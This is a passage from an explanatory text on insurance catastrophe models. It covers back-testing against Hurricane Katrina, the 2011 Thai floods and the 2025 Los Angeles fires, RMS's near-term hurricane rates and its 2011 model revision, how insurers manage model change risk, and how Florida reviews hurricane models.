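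A return period also applies only to a particular portfolio. Insured losses of $67 billion in a year occur about once a century in Latin America, but worldwide that total would be well below average. Similarly, a storm that causes a 100-year loss for one insurer may miss every house that another insures.

Verisk (2026) stresses that the average is not a forecast for the coming year. Industry estimates of insured losses in 2025 range from $107 billion to $129 billion. Losses over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation and growth in property, averaged $134 billion a year, well below the modeled $171 billion. This is only weak evidence that the model is too high, because Verisk puts the 20-year loss at $309 billion, and ten years have a 60% chance of containing no year that bad. Verisk's models cover the types of disaster and regions responsible for 94% of reported insured losses from 2016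 to 2025, and the company says its loss estimates would be slightly higher if it could model the rest.

The return period of a given loss can change quickly. In 2021 Verisk put the 250-year loss at $359 billion. On its 2026 curve, a loss of that size falls between the 20-year loss of $309 billion and the 100-year loss of $477 billion. The average annual loss nearly doubled over the same period, from $87 billion to $171 billion. Verisk estimates that the value of property in the countries it models grew by about 7% a year, which would have raised the average to about $122 billion. Much of the rest came from new models and revisions to old ones, so a change in an insurer's 250-year loss may reflect a new version of the model as well as a change in the risk.

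## Checking the model against Katrina, the Thai floods and the 2025 fires

An insurer can check its model against each disaster that happens, which modelers call back-testing, because it can't wait 250 years to check its 250-year loss. Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the Thai floods of 2011 and the Los Angeles fires of 2025 all cost insurers far more than they had expected, and the claims give some idea of which part of the modeling was at fault.

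### Rerunning an event

Suppose hurricane C hits the town and customers claim $130 million, against the modeled $84 million. Knowing that the model was 35% too low doesn't tell the insurer what to fix. It therefore reruns the storm, replacing the inputs one at a time with what actually happened:

| Correction | Modeled loss | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | $84.0m | |
| Measured winds, which raise mean damage from 30% to 32% | $90.0m | +$6.0m |
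| True rebuilding cost of $360,000 per house | $109.2m | +$19.2m |
| Repair prices 10% higher after the storm | $120.7m | +$11.5m |
| Actual claims | $130.0m | +$9.3m unexplained |

The damage curve may be too low, or adjusters may have paid for flood damage that the policies excluded. The insurer has to sort the claims by cause to find out. The amount attributed to each correction also depends slightly on the order in which the insurer makes them. If it had corrected the house values before the winds, the values would account for $18 million instead of $19.2 million.

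A fair test uses the version of the model and the exposure data that the insurer had the day before the storm. The estimates vendors publish after a disaster are a looser test. Holborn (2005), a reinsurance broker, explained that modelers picked the simulated storms most like the real one, while industry-wide estimates drew on damage surveys. As with Andrew, these estimates don't test the model's assumptions about how often such storms occur.

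A very large loss may mean that the insurer was unlucky or that the model was wrong. Suppose an insurer is 90% sure that some loss has a return period of 500 years, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 50 years. The chance of the loss occurring within ten years is about 2% in the first case and 18% in the second, so if it does occur, the insurer should think the two cases about equally likely. The causes of a loss are better evidence than its size, because if much of the loss came from something the model left out, the model was wrong however rare the storm was. Holborn made a similar point with a slide of model results captioned "This is not a 500-year loss", after Magritte's painting of a pipe. An actual loss reflects legal and economic conditions that the model's simplifying assumptions leave out.

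### Katrina: the first estimates and the final bill

Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. Canadian Underwriter's *Katrina damage estimates range from $9 to $26 billion* (2005) gave the three main vendors' estimates that day. Within two weeks RMS raised its range twice, according to Insurance Journal's *RMS Revises Hurricane Katrina Loss Estimate to $20-$35 Billion* (2005) and a second Insurance Journal report (2005).

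| Date | Estimate by | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August | EQECAT | $9–16bn |
| 29 August | RMS | $10–25bn |
| 29 August | AIR | $12–26bn |
| 2 September | RMS, without the New Orleans flood | $20–35bn |
| 9 September | RMS, with the flood | $40–60bn |

Private insurers eventually paid $41.1 billion on 1.7 million claims, according to Insurance Journal's *Katrina 5 Years Later* (2010). That was 58% more than the top of the highest first-day range. The federal flood insurance program paid another $16.1 billion. Even in October, the data firm ISO, which owned AIR, estimated the industry's loss at only $34.4 billion in *Preliminary Estimate Puts Insured Losses from Hurricane Katrina at $34.4 Billion* (2005).

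RMS's third range did include the final figure, but by then RMS had studied the actual flood. AIR's record is harder to judge. In Verisk's *Through the Eye of the Storm*, former AIR staff recall that their flood work came within 5% of the industry's eventual loss estimates. But AIR Worldwide's final estimate of the industry's insured loss was $26.1 billion, more than a third below what insurers paid, although the two figures may not cover the same losses. A month after the storm, AIR Worldwide (2005) estimated $22.6 billion in flood damage to property in New Orleans, but that figure included uninsured damage, so it can't be checked against claims.

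### What the Katrina models left out

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level behind levees. Katrina's storm surge, the sea water that a hurricane pushes ashore, broke through them and flooded about 80% of the city. The insurance broker WTW wrote in *20 years after Hurricane Katrina* (2025) that insurers had not modeled levee breaches. Naik (2025), in *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers*, wrote that the models had overestimated the levees' strength. These accounts largely agree, because a model without breaches assumes that levees never break. AIR had hired its first flood modeler, Boyko Dodov, only four months before Katrina. After the storm, he traced the edge of the flood by hand on aerial photographs and combined it with terrain data to estimate the water's depth across the city.

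A catastrophe model that includes levees has to simulate both the case where they hold and the case where they break. Suppose a storm would cost insurers $20 billion if the levees held and $45 billion if they broke, and the chance of a break is 20%. The average loss is $25 billion, but the storm would not cost that in either case. A model that used only the average would miss the $45 billion loss, which insurers most need to know about.

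The surge was also higher than the models had assumed for a storm of Katrina's strength. Katrina's winds had weakened to category 3 by landfall, and the hurricane scale then in use paired that category with a surge of 9 to 12 feet. In parts of Mississippi the surge exceeded 25 feet. *Storm Surge, Katrina and Super Cats* (Ellingson, 2007), a presentation for RMS, said the scale didn't account for the storm's size or the inertia of the water, which doesn't subside as quickly as the wind. Munich Re's *The 1906 earthquake and Hurricane Katrina* (2006) cited estimates that the surge caused 20% to 50% of the total insured loss.

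Modeled losses were closer to actual claims for homes than for businesses, according to *Catastrophe modeling*, a May 2006 presentation by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter. Vendors' industry-wide estimates, which use their own property databases, were also closer than the results insurers got by running the models on their own data, which suggests that the insurers' data was a large part of the problem. AIR found replacement values of doubtful accuracy at about 90% of the companies it analysed, according to Post's *The final blow*. Insurers had also miscoded the floating casinos at Biloxi, Mississippi. If an insurer records a casino barge as an ordinary building on land, the model leaves out the chance that the surge will carry it away. Munich Re called the losses on these barges "astounding". It also estimated that damage to offshore oil and gas facilities could account for up to 20%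 of Katrina losses.

Repair prices rose after Katrina because thousands of owners needed builders and materials at once. Insurers call this demand surge. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *US 2005 Storms* (2018) reports that the cost of building a house went from $80 to about $100 per square foot. Munich Re wrote that experts had recommended adding 30 to 40% to Katrina losses, and it considered earlier attempts to model the effect inadequate. Demand surge is worst after the largest disasters, when an insurer is most likely to have used up its reinsurance. If repair prices rose by 25% after hurricane D, the insurer's net loss in the town would rise by 45%, from $84 million to $121.5 million.

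Evacuation added to the damage. Rain came in through broken roofs and torn air-conditioning ducts, and nobody was there to deal with it during two weeks of summer heat. Some businesses lost income even though their buildings were almost intact. Roger Grenier of AIR noticed claims for lost income that did not match the modeled losses, so he and a colleague called hotels. Many had stayed shut for a long time because the whole region had shut down. The models estimated lost income largely from physical damage, so they predicted small losses for these hotels.

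Insurers also paid for damage that their policies did not cover. Standard policies covered wind damage and excluded flood damage, but many houses had both. Munich Re thought that separating the two across about 1.8 million claims was "almost hopeless", and wrote that insurers had paid for some water damage as a result. Ellingson added that overwhelmed insurers check claims less strictly, and that political pressure can lead them to extend cover after the event. Munich Re doubted that anyone could build a proper probabilistic model of demand surge or economic disruption, because the claims data mix all the causes together. This mixing also limits back-testing. If adjusters recorded flood damage as wind damage, a wind curve fitted to those claims will be too high.

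### What the vendors changed

By May 2006 all three vendors had announced new versions of their models. According to Guy Carpenter, RMS's estimate of the average annual hurricane loss rose by 75% for personal policies and 120% for commercial ones, and its estimate of the 100-year loss rose by 40% and 85%. The increases came from higher damage curves, more demand surge and a higher assumed frequency of hurricanes.

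AIR's changes are easier to separate. For commercial property, the new damage curves raised the 100-year loss by 24%. Assuming a higher storm frequency raised it by another 20%, but AIR offered the higher frequency as an alternative and recommended that clients keep the long-term rate. Changes to demand surge added 5 to 7% to 100-year losses.

RMS also created a method for what it called loss amplification, with separate parts for demand surge, damage that grows when repairs are delayed, looser checking of claims and expanded cover. In ProgramBusiness' *Katrina Drove Criticism, Change and Innovation in Cat Models*, Clark called the criticism of the models "partly justified". She said they had improved since Katrina, but the uncertainty around their loss estimates was about as wide as before.

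Demand surge is now a standard part of the models. Verisk says demand surge adds 13% to the average annual loss from US tropical cyclones and 23% to the cost of a 1-in-100-year storm. Levees have had less attention. WTW reports that many models now include the chance of levee failure in New Orleans, but not the failure of smaller flood defences elsewhere.

### Thailand: losses at somebody else's factory

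In October 2011, after months of heavy rain, floodwater from the Chao Phraya river system covered seven industrial estates north of Bangkok, leaving some factories in water for weeks. Moody's *2025 catastrophe review* gives the total economic loss reported at the time as $45 billion. Estimates of the insured loss ranged from roughly $12 billion to $16 billion. No vendor then sold a probabilistic flood model for Thailand, so most insurers had no modeled loss to compare with the claims.

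Some of the losses came from companies whose buildings did not flood. Honda's car factory in Ayutthaya flooded, and Honda had to cut production as far away as North America because it ran short of Thai parts. Toyota's Thai factories stayed dry but stopped because they ran short of parts too. Thailand also made about 40% of the world's hard disk drives. The flood closed factories belonging to Western Digital, one of the largest manufacturers, and computer makers worldwide ran short of drives.

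A company can insure against such losses with contingent business interruption cover, which pays for income lost because a supplier or customer was damaged. Munich Re had already identified it as a likely source of inflated claims after Katrina. A simple version of the calculation is

claim = daily profit × share of output affected × (days supplier is closed − days of stock − waiting period),

up to the policy's limit. Take a computer maker that earns $1 million a day and gets drives for 40% of its output from one Thai factory. The factory closes for 75 days, the computer maker has 15 days of stock, and the policy pays nothing for the first 10 days. The loss is $20 million, and with a $10 million limit the insurer pays $10 million.

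If an insurer has 200 such customers in twenty countries, and 60 of them rely on the same group of estates, it could owe $600 million for one flood. Because none of those 60 customers has an address in Thailand, an insurer that added up the value of all the Thai buildings it covered would have left out the entire $600 million.

Insurers could not see this accumulation because their exposure data described the buildings that policyholders owned or used, not their suppliers. Policies often covered unnamed suppliers up to a limit, so insurers had no list to check. Asking clients would have helped only partly, because a car maker knows who sells it a gearbox but may not know who makes the chip inside. The Tohoku earthquake had interrupted the supply of car parts in the same way seven months earlier, but that left most insurers too little time to collect the data before the Thai flood.

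A catastrophe model would have needed more than a flood map, because the formula depends on how long a factory stays closed and how quickly its customers can find another supplier, and the depth of the water doesn't directly determine either.

### The Los Angeles fires

The Palisades and Eaton fires broke out on 7 January 2025 and destroyed about 16,000 structures. On 17 January, Moody's estimated the insured loss at $20 billion to $30 billion. By the middle of the year, the industry's losses had reached about $40 billion, according to slides published by the climate research program US CLIVAR. Verisk puts the economic loss at $53 billion to $65 billion and the insured share at 65 to 70%, which implies an insured loss of $34 billion to $46 billion.

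Three months later, a Moody's team visited the burned neighbourhoods and found that an irrigated cemetery had stopped the fire's westward spread in Altadena, and that wooden fences and shrubs had carried fire between houses. Moody's concluded that these observations supported the assumptions in its model. The observations are good evidence about how the fire spread, but they don't explain why the loss estimate was at least $10 billion too low.

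Moody's probably underestimated the cost of the damage, since the two fires had burned nearly all of their final area by 12 January, five days before the estimate. A loss of $40 billion is about $2.5 million per destroyed structure, compared with $1.2 million to $1.8 million for Moody's range. Part of that money went to houses that were still standing. Moody's reported that smoke often led to claims of tens of thousands of dollars for a single unburned property. Rebuilding costs and generous settlements may explain more of the gap, but only a breakdown of the claims would show how much.

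### Thunderstorms and the "modeled range"

Severe thunderstorms cost US insurers $51 billion in 2025, the third year in a row above $50 billion, according to Rosanes in *Why your carrier's storm model vintage matters at renewal*. Reinsurance News reported that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re attributes an estimated 80 to 90% of the annual growth in these losses this century to economic and social causes rather than weather. These causes include higher construction costs, labour shortages and more litigation over claims.

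According to Wells (2026), Gallagher Re measured the growth from 2008, when the yearly loss first passed $10 billion. An increase from $10 billion to $51 billion in 17 years is about 10% a year, so weather would account for only one or two percentage points of that. These figures are nominal, so the economic causes include ordinary inflation. The finding still implies that better storm simulations would correct only a small part of the error in a model with out-of-date repair and legal costs.

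Verisk says that the fires and thunderstorms of 2025 "fell within the modeled range". That is probably true, but it is a weak test because almost any real year would. Verisk's catalog has 100,000 simulated years, including some with hardly any large disasters and some far worse than anything on record. Errors can also cancel out in the yearly total. In 2025, fire losses set a record, but no hurricane made landfall in the continental United States.

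The result also depends on the edition of Verisk's model. The 2024 edition, the last before 2025 began, gave an average annual loss of $120 billion. That is near the middle of the industry's estimates of 2025 losses, which would make 2025 an ordinary year. Verisk describes 2025 as a "down" year compared with the much higher average in its 2026 edition. An insurer testing the model has to use the earlier figure, because Verisk had already seen the 2025 losses when it published the later one.

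A stricter test would find the percentile of each year's loss on the curve published before that year began. If the model is right, about one year in ten should exceed the 10-year loss. But ten years of data are too few for this test to reliably catch even serious errors. Suppose the true chance of exceeding the modeled 10-year loss is 20% a year instead of 10%. An insurer that rejected the model after three or more such years in ten would catch the error only 32% of the time, and would reject a correct model 7% of the time. Testing each peril and region separately gives more data, as long as the losses are reasonably independent.

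### What insurers could have known beforehand

The hazard part of the models failed in New Orleans because it left out levee breaches and underestimated the surge. The exposure data and the assumptions about what insurers would pay were also wrong. In Thailand, most insurers had no hazard model, and their exposure data left out suppliers. The 2025 errors seem to be mainly in estimates of the cost of repairing damage and settling claims. In Tohoku and Christchurch, by contrast, the main error was that mapmakers had left out the earthquake or the fault that caused it.

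Most of this information was available. Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of New Orleans in 1965 and left 60,000 people homeless, and Ellingson's measurements show land in the area sinking by 7 to 23 mm a year. According to Munich Re, the journal *Civil Engineering* described a disaster much like Katrina in 2003. The Thai estates stood on a river plain with a long history of floods, and an insurer could at least have added up the value of the factories it covered there.

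The figures for Los Angeles were even easier to find. The California FAIR Plan, the state-backed insurer for people who can't get cover elsewhere, had $2.95 billion of residential exposure in the Pacific Palisades ZIP code by September 2024, up from $436 million four years earlier. It expected to lose about $4 billion in the two fires and charged the state's other insurers $1 billion to keep paying claims. An insurer that had stopped selling policies in Pacific Palisades could therefore still have to help pay for the fire there, much as Florida's surviving insurers had to pay their failed competitors' claims after Andrew.

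Such warnings are easier to pick out after a disaster. An insurer that had acted on every article about a vulnerable city would have turned away business in many places that have not flooded or burned since, and lost those premiums to competitors.

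## Updating the model: a changing climate and the 2011 hurricane revision

Each storm in an event set has an annual rate, which modelers usually estimate from a century or more of records. If the climate has changed over that period, the long-run average may be wrong for the coming year, which is the year an insurer has to price. After Katrina, RMS began recommending a five-year forecast of hurricane rates instead of the long-run average, and in 2011 it rebuilt most of its US hurricane model. Both times, many insurers' modeled losses jumped although the buildings they covered had not changed.

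### The long-run average or the next five years

A long hurricane record gives a precise average, but conditions may have changed since much of it was collected. Using only recent years reflects current conditions better but makes the average noisier. Clark (2009) put the long-run average at 1.7 US hurricane landfalls a year, higher than the 1.31 in her 1986 paper. At 1.7 a year, the standard error of the average is 8% for a century of records and 24% for ten years. If hurricanes had become 20% more frequent ten years ago, the count since then would probably not reveal it.

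RMS said Atlantic hurricane activity had increased since 1995 and would stay high for at least another ten years, according to Claims Journal's *RMS Defends 'Near Term' Hurricane Model, Denies Collusion* (2007). A long-run average includes both active and quiet phases, so it would underestimate hurricane activity during an active phase.

RMS based its first forecast on the estimates of four scientists. St. John (2010), in *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, an investigation for the Sarasota Herald-Tribune, reported that RMS met them in a Bermuda hotel room one Saturday in October 2005. RMS asked how many hurricanes would form between 2006 and 2010, how many would reach land, how many would reach the Caribbean, and how long the trend would last. Their estimates differed but were all above the historical average, and RMS took the mean. This raised its estimated rate of major hurricanes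 (category 3 or higher) striking the United States from 0.63 a year to 0.90.

Jim Elsner of Florida State University, one of the four, also wanted to discuss where the storms would land, because his research suggested activity would move north towards the Carolinas. The facilitator said there was no time, and RMS placed most of the increase in Florida. RMS presented the result as a scientific consensus, but Elsner told St. John, "We were just winging it." Kerry Emanuel of MIT also came to doubt any five-year forecast of major hurricanes. Tom Knutson of NOAA said he would give the same answers again.

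The new hurricane rates raised modeled average annual losses by about 40% in Florida, the Gulf and the Southeast and by 25 to 30% farther north, according to Insurance Journal's *Modeler RMS Reaffirms Hurricane Loss Projections Through 2011* (2006). A. M. Best adopted them in December 2005, five months before RMS finished the model, and used them to test whether insurers could survive two 100-year hurricanes in a row. St. John calculated that the industry needed another $82 billion to pass. State Farm raised its estimate of potential hurricane losses by $1.5 billion and bought more reinsurance from its parent, which led to a 47% rate increase for its Florida customers.

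In 2008 RMS changed its method and asked seven experts to rank 39 statistical models. The forecast rate of major landfalls fell by 11%, to 0.8. St. John wrote that the risk had dropped by a third, but only the rate's excess over the long-run average fell by about that much. Roger Pielke, one of the seven, later ranked the same models with a random number generator and got nearly the same answer. The forecast evidently depended more on which models RMS had listed than on the experts' judgment. By 2013 the company was combining nine models, including the long-run average, according to slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2013).

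### The landfalls that followed

St. John reported that RMS had forecast 11 or more US hurricane landfalls for 2006 to 2010, most of them in Florida. Four hurricanes made landfall, none in Florida, compared with a long-run average of 8.5 over five years. If landfalls follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of four or fewer is 7% at the long-run rate and 1.5% at the forecast rate. Exactly four landfalls were about four times as likely at the long-run rate as at the forecast rate. This is moderate evidence against the forecast, but RMS had some reason to say that one five-year lull did not disprove it.

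The loss estimates were further off. Artemis, a catastrophe bond news site, reported Clark's comparison of $15.2 billion in actual losses with the $60 billion to $68 billion that the three vendors' near-term models implied. The $50 billion implied by the long-run average was also far too high. But five-year loss totals are a poor test because they depend heavily on whether one storm strikes Miami. RMS replied in PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that its rates were estimates of an annual average, not predictions of how many hurricanes would make landfall. Clark, who by then ran her own consulting firm, also had a stake in the argument.

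Five-year forecasts also did poorly over the longer record. No major hurricane struck the United States from 2006 to 2016, and about ten did from 2017 to 2025. Over the whole 20 years that is roughly 0.5 a year, closer to the old 0.63 than to the forecast 0.90. An insurer using the long-run average would have been roughly right over the full period, but would have greatly overestimated the rate through 2016 and greatly underestimated it afterward.

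The other vendors also introduced near-term models in 2006. AIR's first version raised loss estimates by 40%. A year later, AIR stopped forecasting sea temperatures and used hurricane rates from past years with warm oceans, which reduced the increase to 16%. Florida never accepted a near-term model for setting home insurance rates.

### Reweighting the event set

A modeler can often adjust for a changed climate in the same way as when calibrating the event set, by changing only the storms' rates. The modeler sorts the storms into groups, such as major hurricanes striking the Gulf, chooses a factor w for each group, and multiplies every storm's rate λ by its group's factor. With L as the loss from each storm,

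average annual loss = Σ wᵢ λᵢ Lᵢ.

The factors can come from a forecast, warm years in the record, or a simulation. For its 2011 version, RMS ran a storm-track model with warmed and with historical sea temperatures and compared where the storms made landfall (Kistler, 2011, *RMS Version 2011 Atlantic Hurricane Models Update*).

If hurricanes C and D, the two worst for the town with 1,000 insured houses, become 20% more frequent, C's rate rises from 0.008 to 0.0096 and D's from 0.002 to 0.0024. In the last column of the table, the weaker hurricane B also becomes 20% less frequent.

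| Measure | Original rates | 20% more of C and D | Also 20% fewer of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $1.68m | $1.87m | $1.73m |
| 1-in-200 loss | $84m | $84m | $84m |
| Average of the worst 0.5% of years | $108m | $113m | $113m |
| Reinsurers' average annual payment | $0.47m | $0.57m | $0.57m |

The 1-in-200 loss stays at $84 million because D's rate is still well below 0.005, the rate at which this loss would jump. The reinsurers' average payment rises by the full 20% because their contract pays only for C and D, so they may need to raise their price even though the insurer's 1-in-200 loss has not changed.

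Reweighting works only for storms already in the event set. A warmer sea could produce a stronger storm than any in the set, and a higher sea level would make the surge from hurricane D more damaging without making D more frequent. In both cases, the modeler has to simulate the storms again or recalculate the losses.

### How much the climate has changed the losses

The evidence for stronger hurricanes is better than the evidence for more of them. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that the share of tropical cyclones reaching category 3 or higher had probably increased over the previous four decades. It expected warming to keep raising the share of the most intense storms, along with peak winds and rainfall, while the total number of storms worldwide fell or stayed about the same. The last column of the table shows a similar pattern, with the average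 annual loss rising by only 3% but losses in the worst years rising as much as they do without the reduction in B.

Global findings still don't give an insurer a rate for one coast. Liberty Mutual Reinsurance's *Implementation of Model change and On Going Issues* (2012) compared the increases that RMS and AIR assumed over their own long-run rates. For all US hurricane landfalls, these were 21% and 10%. For major hurricanes, the regional differences were much larger:

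| Region | RMS, near-term | AIR, warm years |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf | 33% | 10% |
| Southeast | 58% | 29% |
| Northeast | 25% | 1% |
| Florida's Atlantic coast | 61% | 13% |

If the town were on Florida's Atlantic coast and C and D were its major hurricanes, its average annual loss would be $1.80 million with AIR's factor and $2.27 million with RMS's. AIR had only 60 warm years and 48 cool ones to compare, and most of the RMS figures fell inside AIR's 95% confidence intervals, so the record could not show which vendor was right.

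Growth in property values has raised losses more than climate change has. Verisk's *2025 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses* (2025) attributes an increase of about 1% a year in the average annual loss across all perils to climate change. Property values grew by roughly 7% a year from 2020 to 2024, of which the report attributes about 4.4 percentage points to higher prices and 2.8 to new construction. In North America, prices alone rose by 5.3% a year.

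At that pace, rebuilding costs in the town would be 20% higher within four years. If the deductible stayed at $6,000, the average annual loss would rise to $2.18 million and the 1-in-200 loss to $102 million. Both increases are larger than those caused by the 20% increase in severe hurricanes. But premiums tend to rise with the sum insured, while they rise with the hazard only if the insurer charges more per dollar of cover. A 1% increase in hazard can therefore hurt an insurer more than a 1% increase in values. Verisk's 1% is also an average, so the change for one peril or region could be much larger.

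### What RMS changed in version 11

RMS released version 11 of its US hurricane model on 28 February 2011. RMS staff told Louisiana state officials that it was the first update since 2003 to cover all four parts of the model, according to the minutes of the Louisiana Property and Casualty Insurance Commission's *Full Commission Meeting* (2011).

The most important scientific change was to how the model weakened hurricanes over land. A hurricane weakens there as the low pressure at its centre fills, but scientists had detailed measurements of this for only about the previous 20 years. RMS used a numerical weather model to simulate more than 1,000 years of landfalls, about 40 times as many storms as in the record, and fitted new rates of weakening to them. With these rates, many simulated storms stayed strong farther inland. Hurricane Ike's inland winds in 2008 had a return period of more than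 500 years in the old version and were much less rare in the new one. RMS offered this as a check on the model, but it is a weak one because RMS had seen Ike before building the new version. The method also appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2010, which is somewhat better support.

Newer research on friction over the sea lowered the modeled winds in some places on the coast.

RMS also revised its damage curves using billions of dollars of claims, including over $2 billion from Ike. Around Houston, roofs had failed at lower wind speeds than building codes and engineering principles predicted. RMS divided the coast into 14 regions instead of six and treated buildings near the sea as sturdier than those inland. Kistler also reported that some clients had undervalued their apartment buildings by as much as 40 to 50%. These low values affect the damage curves as well as the clients' exposure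 data, because dividing a claim by too low a value gives too high a damage ratio.

The new storm-surge model simulated the surge over a storm's whole life. The earlier method, which had failed for Katrina, estimated it from the storm's strength at landfall. Users could also choose how much leakage to expect, meaning water damage paid under wind policies.

The table shows how the average annual loss changed in six states, according to RMS. The figures are based on long-run hurricane rates and RMS's own database of insured property.

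| State | Commercial | Residential |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | +89% | +76% |
| Georgia | +85% | +67% |
| Louisiana | +66% | +42% |
| Florida | +2% | −11% |
| Mississippi | −14% | −3% |
| Alabama | −27% | −34% |

For the six states together, the loss rose by only about 8%, because Florida had three-quarters of the total and its loss fell by 6%. Percentages could also be misleading for places with little risk. In Caddo Parish, in the far north-west of Louisiana, the modeled hurricane loss rose by 8,402%, but only to seven cents per $1,000 of property. In RMS's hypothetical example, the homeowner's total premium there would have risen by 4%.

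RMS left its long-run landfall rates unchanged but raised its near-term rates, although it told the Louisiana officials that it had not changed the frequency of landfalls. With the near-term rates and storm surge included, the industry's 100-year loss rose by 51%, according to Liberty Mutual Reinsurance, and the new near-term rates accounted for 59% of that increase. The reinsurance broker Aon Benfield reported in 2011 that most insurers accepted the model's new inland winds but struggled to accept a higher frequency of hurricanes after five years with few landfalls.

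Insurers also had trouble preparing for the change. RMS had given guidance for a year before the release, but it was for the whole industry, and clients couldn't run the new version on their own policies until it was released. Aon Benfield compared the guidance with what its clients found when they ran the model. In Texas the 100-year loss rose by 105%, as the guidance had indicated. In the Gulf region it rose by 93%, compared with 46% in the guidance, and in the Southeast by 85%, compared with 43%. Kistler said a client's result could differ from the industry's because of the kinds of buildings it covered, the terms of its policies and where its customers were concentrated.

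### Capital, ratings and reinsurance

Liberty Mutual Reinsurance pointed out that the size of the revision depended on how it was measured. The 100-year loss had risen by about 50%, but the annual chance of reaching the old 100-year loss had risen by 150%, making it a 40-year loss. A reinsurance contract that began to pay at the old 100-year loss was now two and a half times as likely to pay.

Some catastrophe bonds faced the same problem. Investors in these bonds lose principal if a defined disaster occurs, and a bond's rating depends heavily on the modeled chance of that loss. *S&P Puts 17 Cat Bonds on CreditWatch/Negative Due to RMS Model Change* (Insurance Journal, 2011) reports that the rating agency Standard & Poor's warned in April 2011 that it might downgrade 17 of them. It later removed one from the list that RMS had not modeled. It lowered six of the first ten ratings it reviewed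 (Insurance Journal, 2011) and five more by the end of July (Artemis, 2011).

Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011) quotes Michael Kerner, who ran Zurich's corporate business in North America, calling this "a silly thing" because the bonds covered exactly the same exposure as before. But a rating is an estimate of the chance of loss, so better evidence about winds in Texas is a good reason to change it. The same release also included a near-term forecast that had just missed by a wide margin, which is a much weaker reason.

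Kerner worried that the agencies would treat insurers the same way. In January 2011, A. M. Best had said it would give no grace period to companies whose results worsened, according to GC Capital Ideas' *2011 Reinsurance Renewal Rates* (2011), a Guy Carpenter report. By June the agency had softened its position, and Kistler quoted it as saying that "Model change alone does not change ratings". It mostly wanted to hear how companies planned to manage the higher figures.

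Guy Carpenter had also expected insurers to buy more reinsurance. The Bermuda reinsurer RenaissanceRe told investors that fewer than expected had bought extra cover at the start of 2012, according to Statementdog's transcript of the call. It estimated that US catastrophe reinsurance prices rose by about 10%, but by about 25% for insurers with recent losses. Robert Hartwig of the Insurance Information Institute said the model "wasn't the driving factor that many people thought it would be", in PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Version 11.0 Impact on Jan. 1 Renewal Rates* (2012). Nobody can cleanly separate the model's effect from that of the 2011 earthquakes, the Thai floods and a very costly tornado season. Reinsurers had plenty of capital throughout, which limited how far prices could rise.

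According to Leader's Edge (2011), RMS was claiming by October 2011 that 90% of its clients had adopted the new version. Adopting it did not mean accepting its results. Guy Carpenter's June 2012 presentation *Catastrophe modeling* reported that companies generally did not run it with every option switched on. Many insurers went back to the long-run rates, rejected the default for leakage, or averaged the results with another vendor's. Others could not easily leave RMS because they had built their pricing and monitoring systems around its output.

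Competitors used the disruption to win business. AIR's chief executive, Ming Lee, said a robust model should not need dramatic updates. But stability is a weak test of a model. One that left out the data from Hurricane Ike would have been stable, but its estimates for Texas would have been too low.

### Later versions and model change risk

In 2013 RMS released version 13, which generally lowered modeled losses. PropertyCasualty360 (2013) reported that RMS now forecast fewer landfalls for 2013 to 2017 and had revised its assumptions about leakage, two of the parts of the model that insurers had disputed most. However, Insurance Insider's *RMS v13 lifts Florida long-term hurricane risk amid overall fall* reported that the long-run estimate for Florida rose. A 2017 update revised both the long-run and near-term rates, according to Bradford (2018).

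Insurers call the chance that a new version will upset their prices, capital or reinsurance model change risk. The usual first defence is to run both versions on the same policies, so that growth in the portfolio does not look like an effect of the model. The insurer then switches on the new parts one at a time and keeps a log of the results. Suppose that, since last year, rebuilding costs in the town have risen by 5%, and a new version makes C and D 20% more frequent and raises all damage by 10%:

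| Step | Average annual loss | 1-in-200 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's result | $1.68m | $84.0m |
| Old version, new house values | $1.81m | $88.5m |
| New storm rates | $2.01m | $88.5m |
| New damage curves | $2.29m | $98.0m |

The average annual loss has risen by 37% since last year, but the new version raised it by only 27%, from $1.81 million to $2.29 million. The log also lets the insurer accept one part of the update and question another. It could adopt the new damage curves, if its own claims support them, and keep the old storm rates. Without a log, it would have to choose between the two totals.

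Many firms also phase changes in. The town's insurer might use the midpoint between the two versions, an average annual loss of $2.05 million, for a year and then switch to the full figure. If the new version is right, the insurer will have underpriced a year of policies. If the next version moves back down, as version 13 did in many places, the insurer will have avoided raising prices by the full amount and then cutting them again.

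The phasing can be self-serving. Liberty Mutual Reinsurance noted that companies took one to two years to adopt a version that raised loss estimates but immediately adopted one that lowered them. By contrast, a broker told St. John that reinsurance underwriters had quickly adopted RMS's near-term rates after Katrina, when these raised loss estimates, but many ignored the 2008 reduction. Higher estimates then helped to justify higher prices, whereas in 2011 reinsurance was plentiful and a higher estimate mostly meant holding more capital. An insurer can avoid this bias by setting its schedule before it sees the new results.

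Evaluating model revisions takes staff. Gao cites a 2025 survey by the broker Aon in which only 27% of institutions had a dedicated team to evaluate models. An insurer without one has to rely on its broker or the vendor's guidance.

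## Who checks the models: review bodies, vendors and an insurer's own view

Many insurers lack the staff to examine a vendor's model in detail, and vendors treat the details as trade secrets. In Florida, a state panel with access to those secrets has reviewed hurricane models since the 1990s, and California began to review wildfire models in 2025. Neither state's review can establish whether a model suits the policies a particular insurer sells.

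### How Florida reviews a hurricane model

In 1995, after disputes over model-based rate increases that followed Hurricane Andrew, the legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, partly to resolve conflicts among actuaries. Under the law, reproduced in the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), the commission is a panel of experts with twelve unpaid members. Six are officials or actuaries from public bodies, including the state's insurance consumer advocate, the head of its hurricane reinsurance fund and the head of Citizens, the state-backed insurer. The other six are an insurance company's actuary and university specialists in insurance finance, statistics, computer design, meteorology and structural engineering.

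Five of the twelve seats on the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology were empty in November 2025, according to its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). The Commission had no meteorologist, statistician or computer expert. It needs seven members present to hold a vote, so a single absence would have prevented one. A professional team of eleven outside specialists does much of the technical work.

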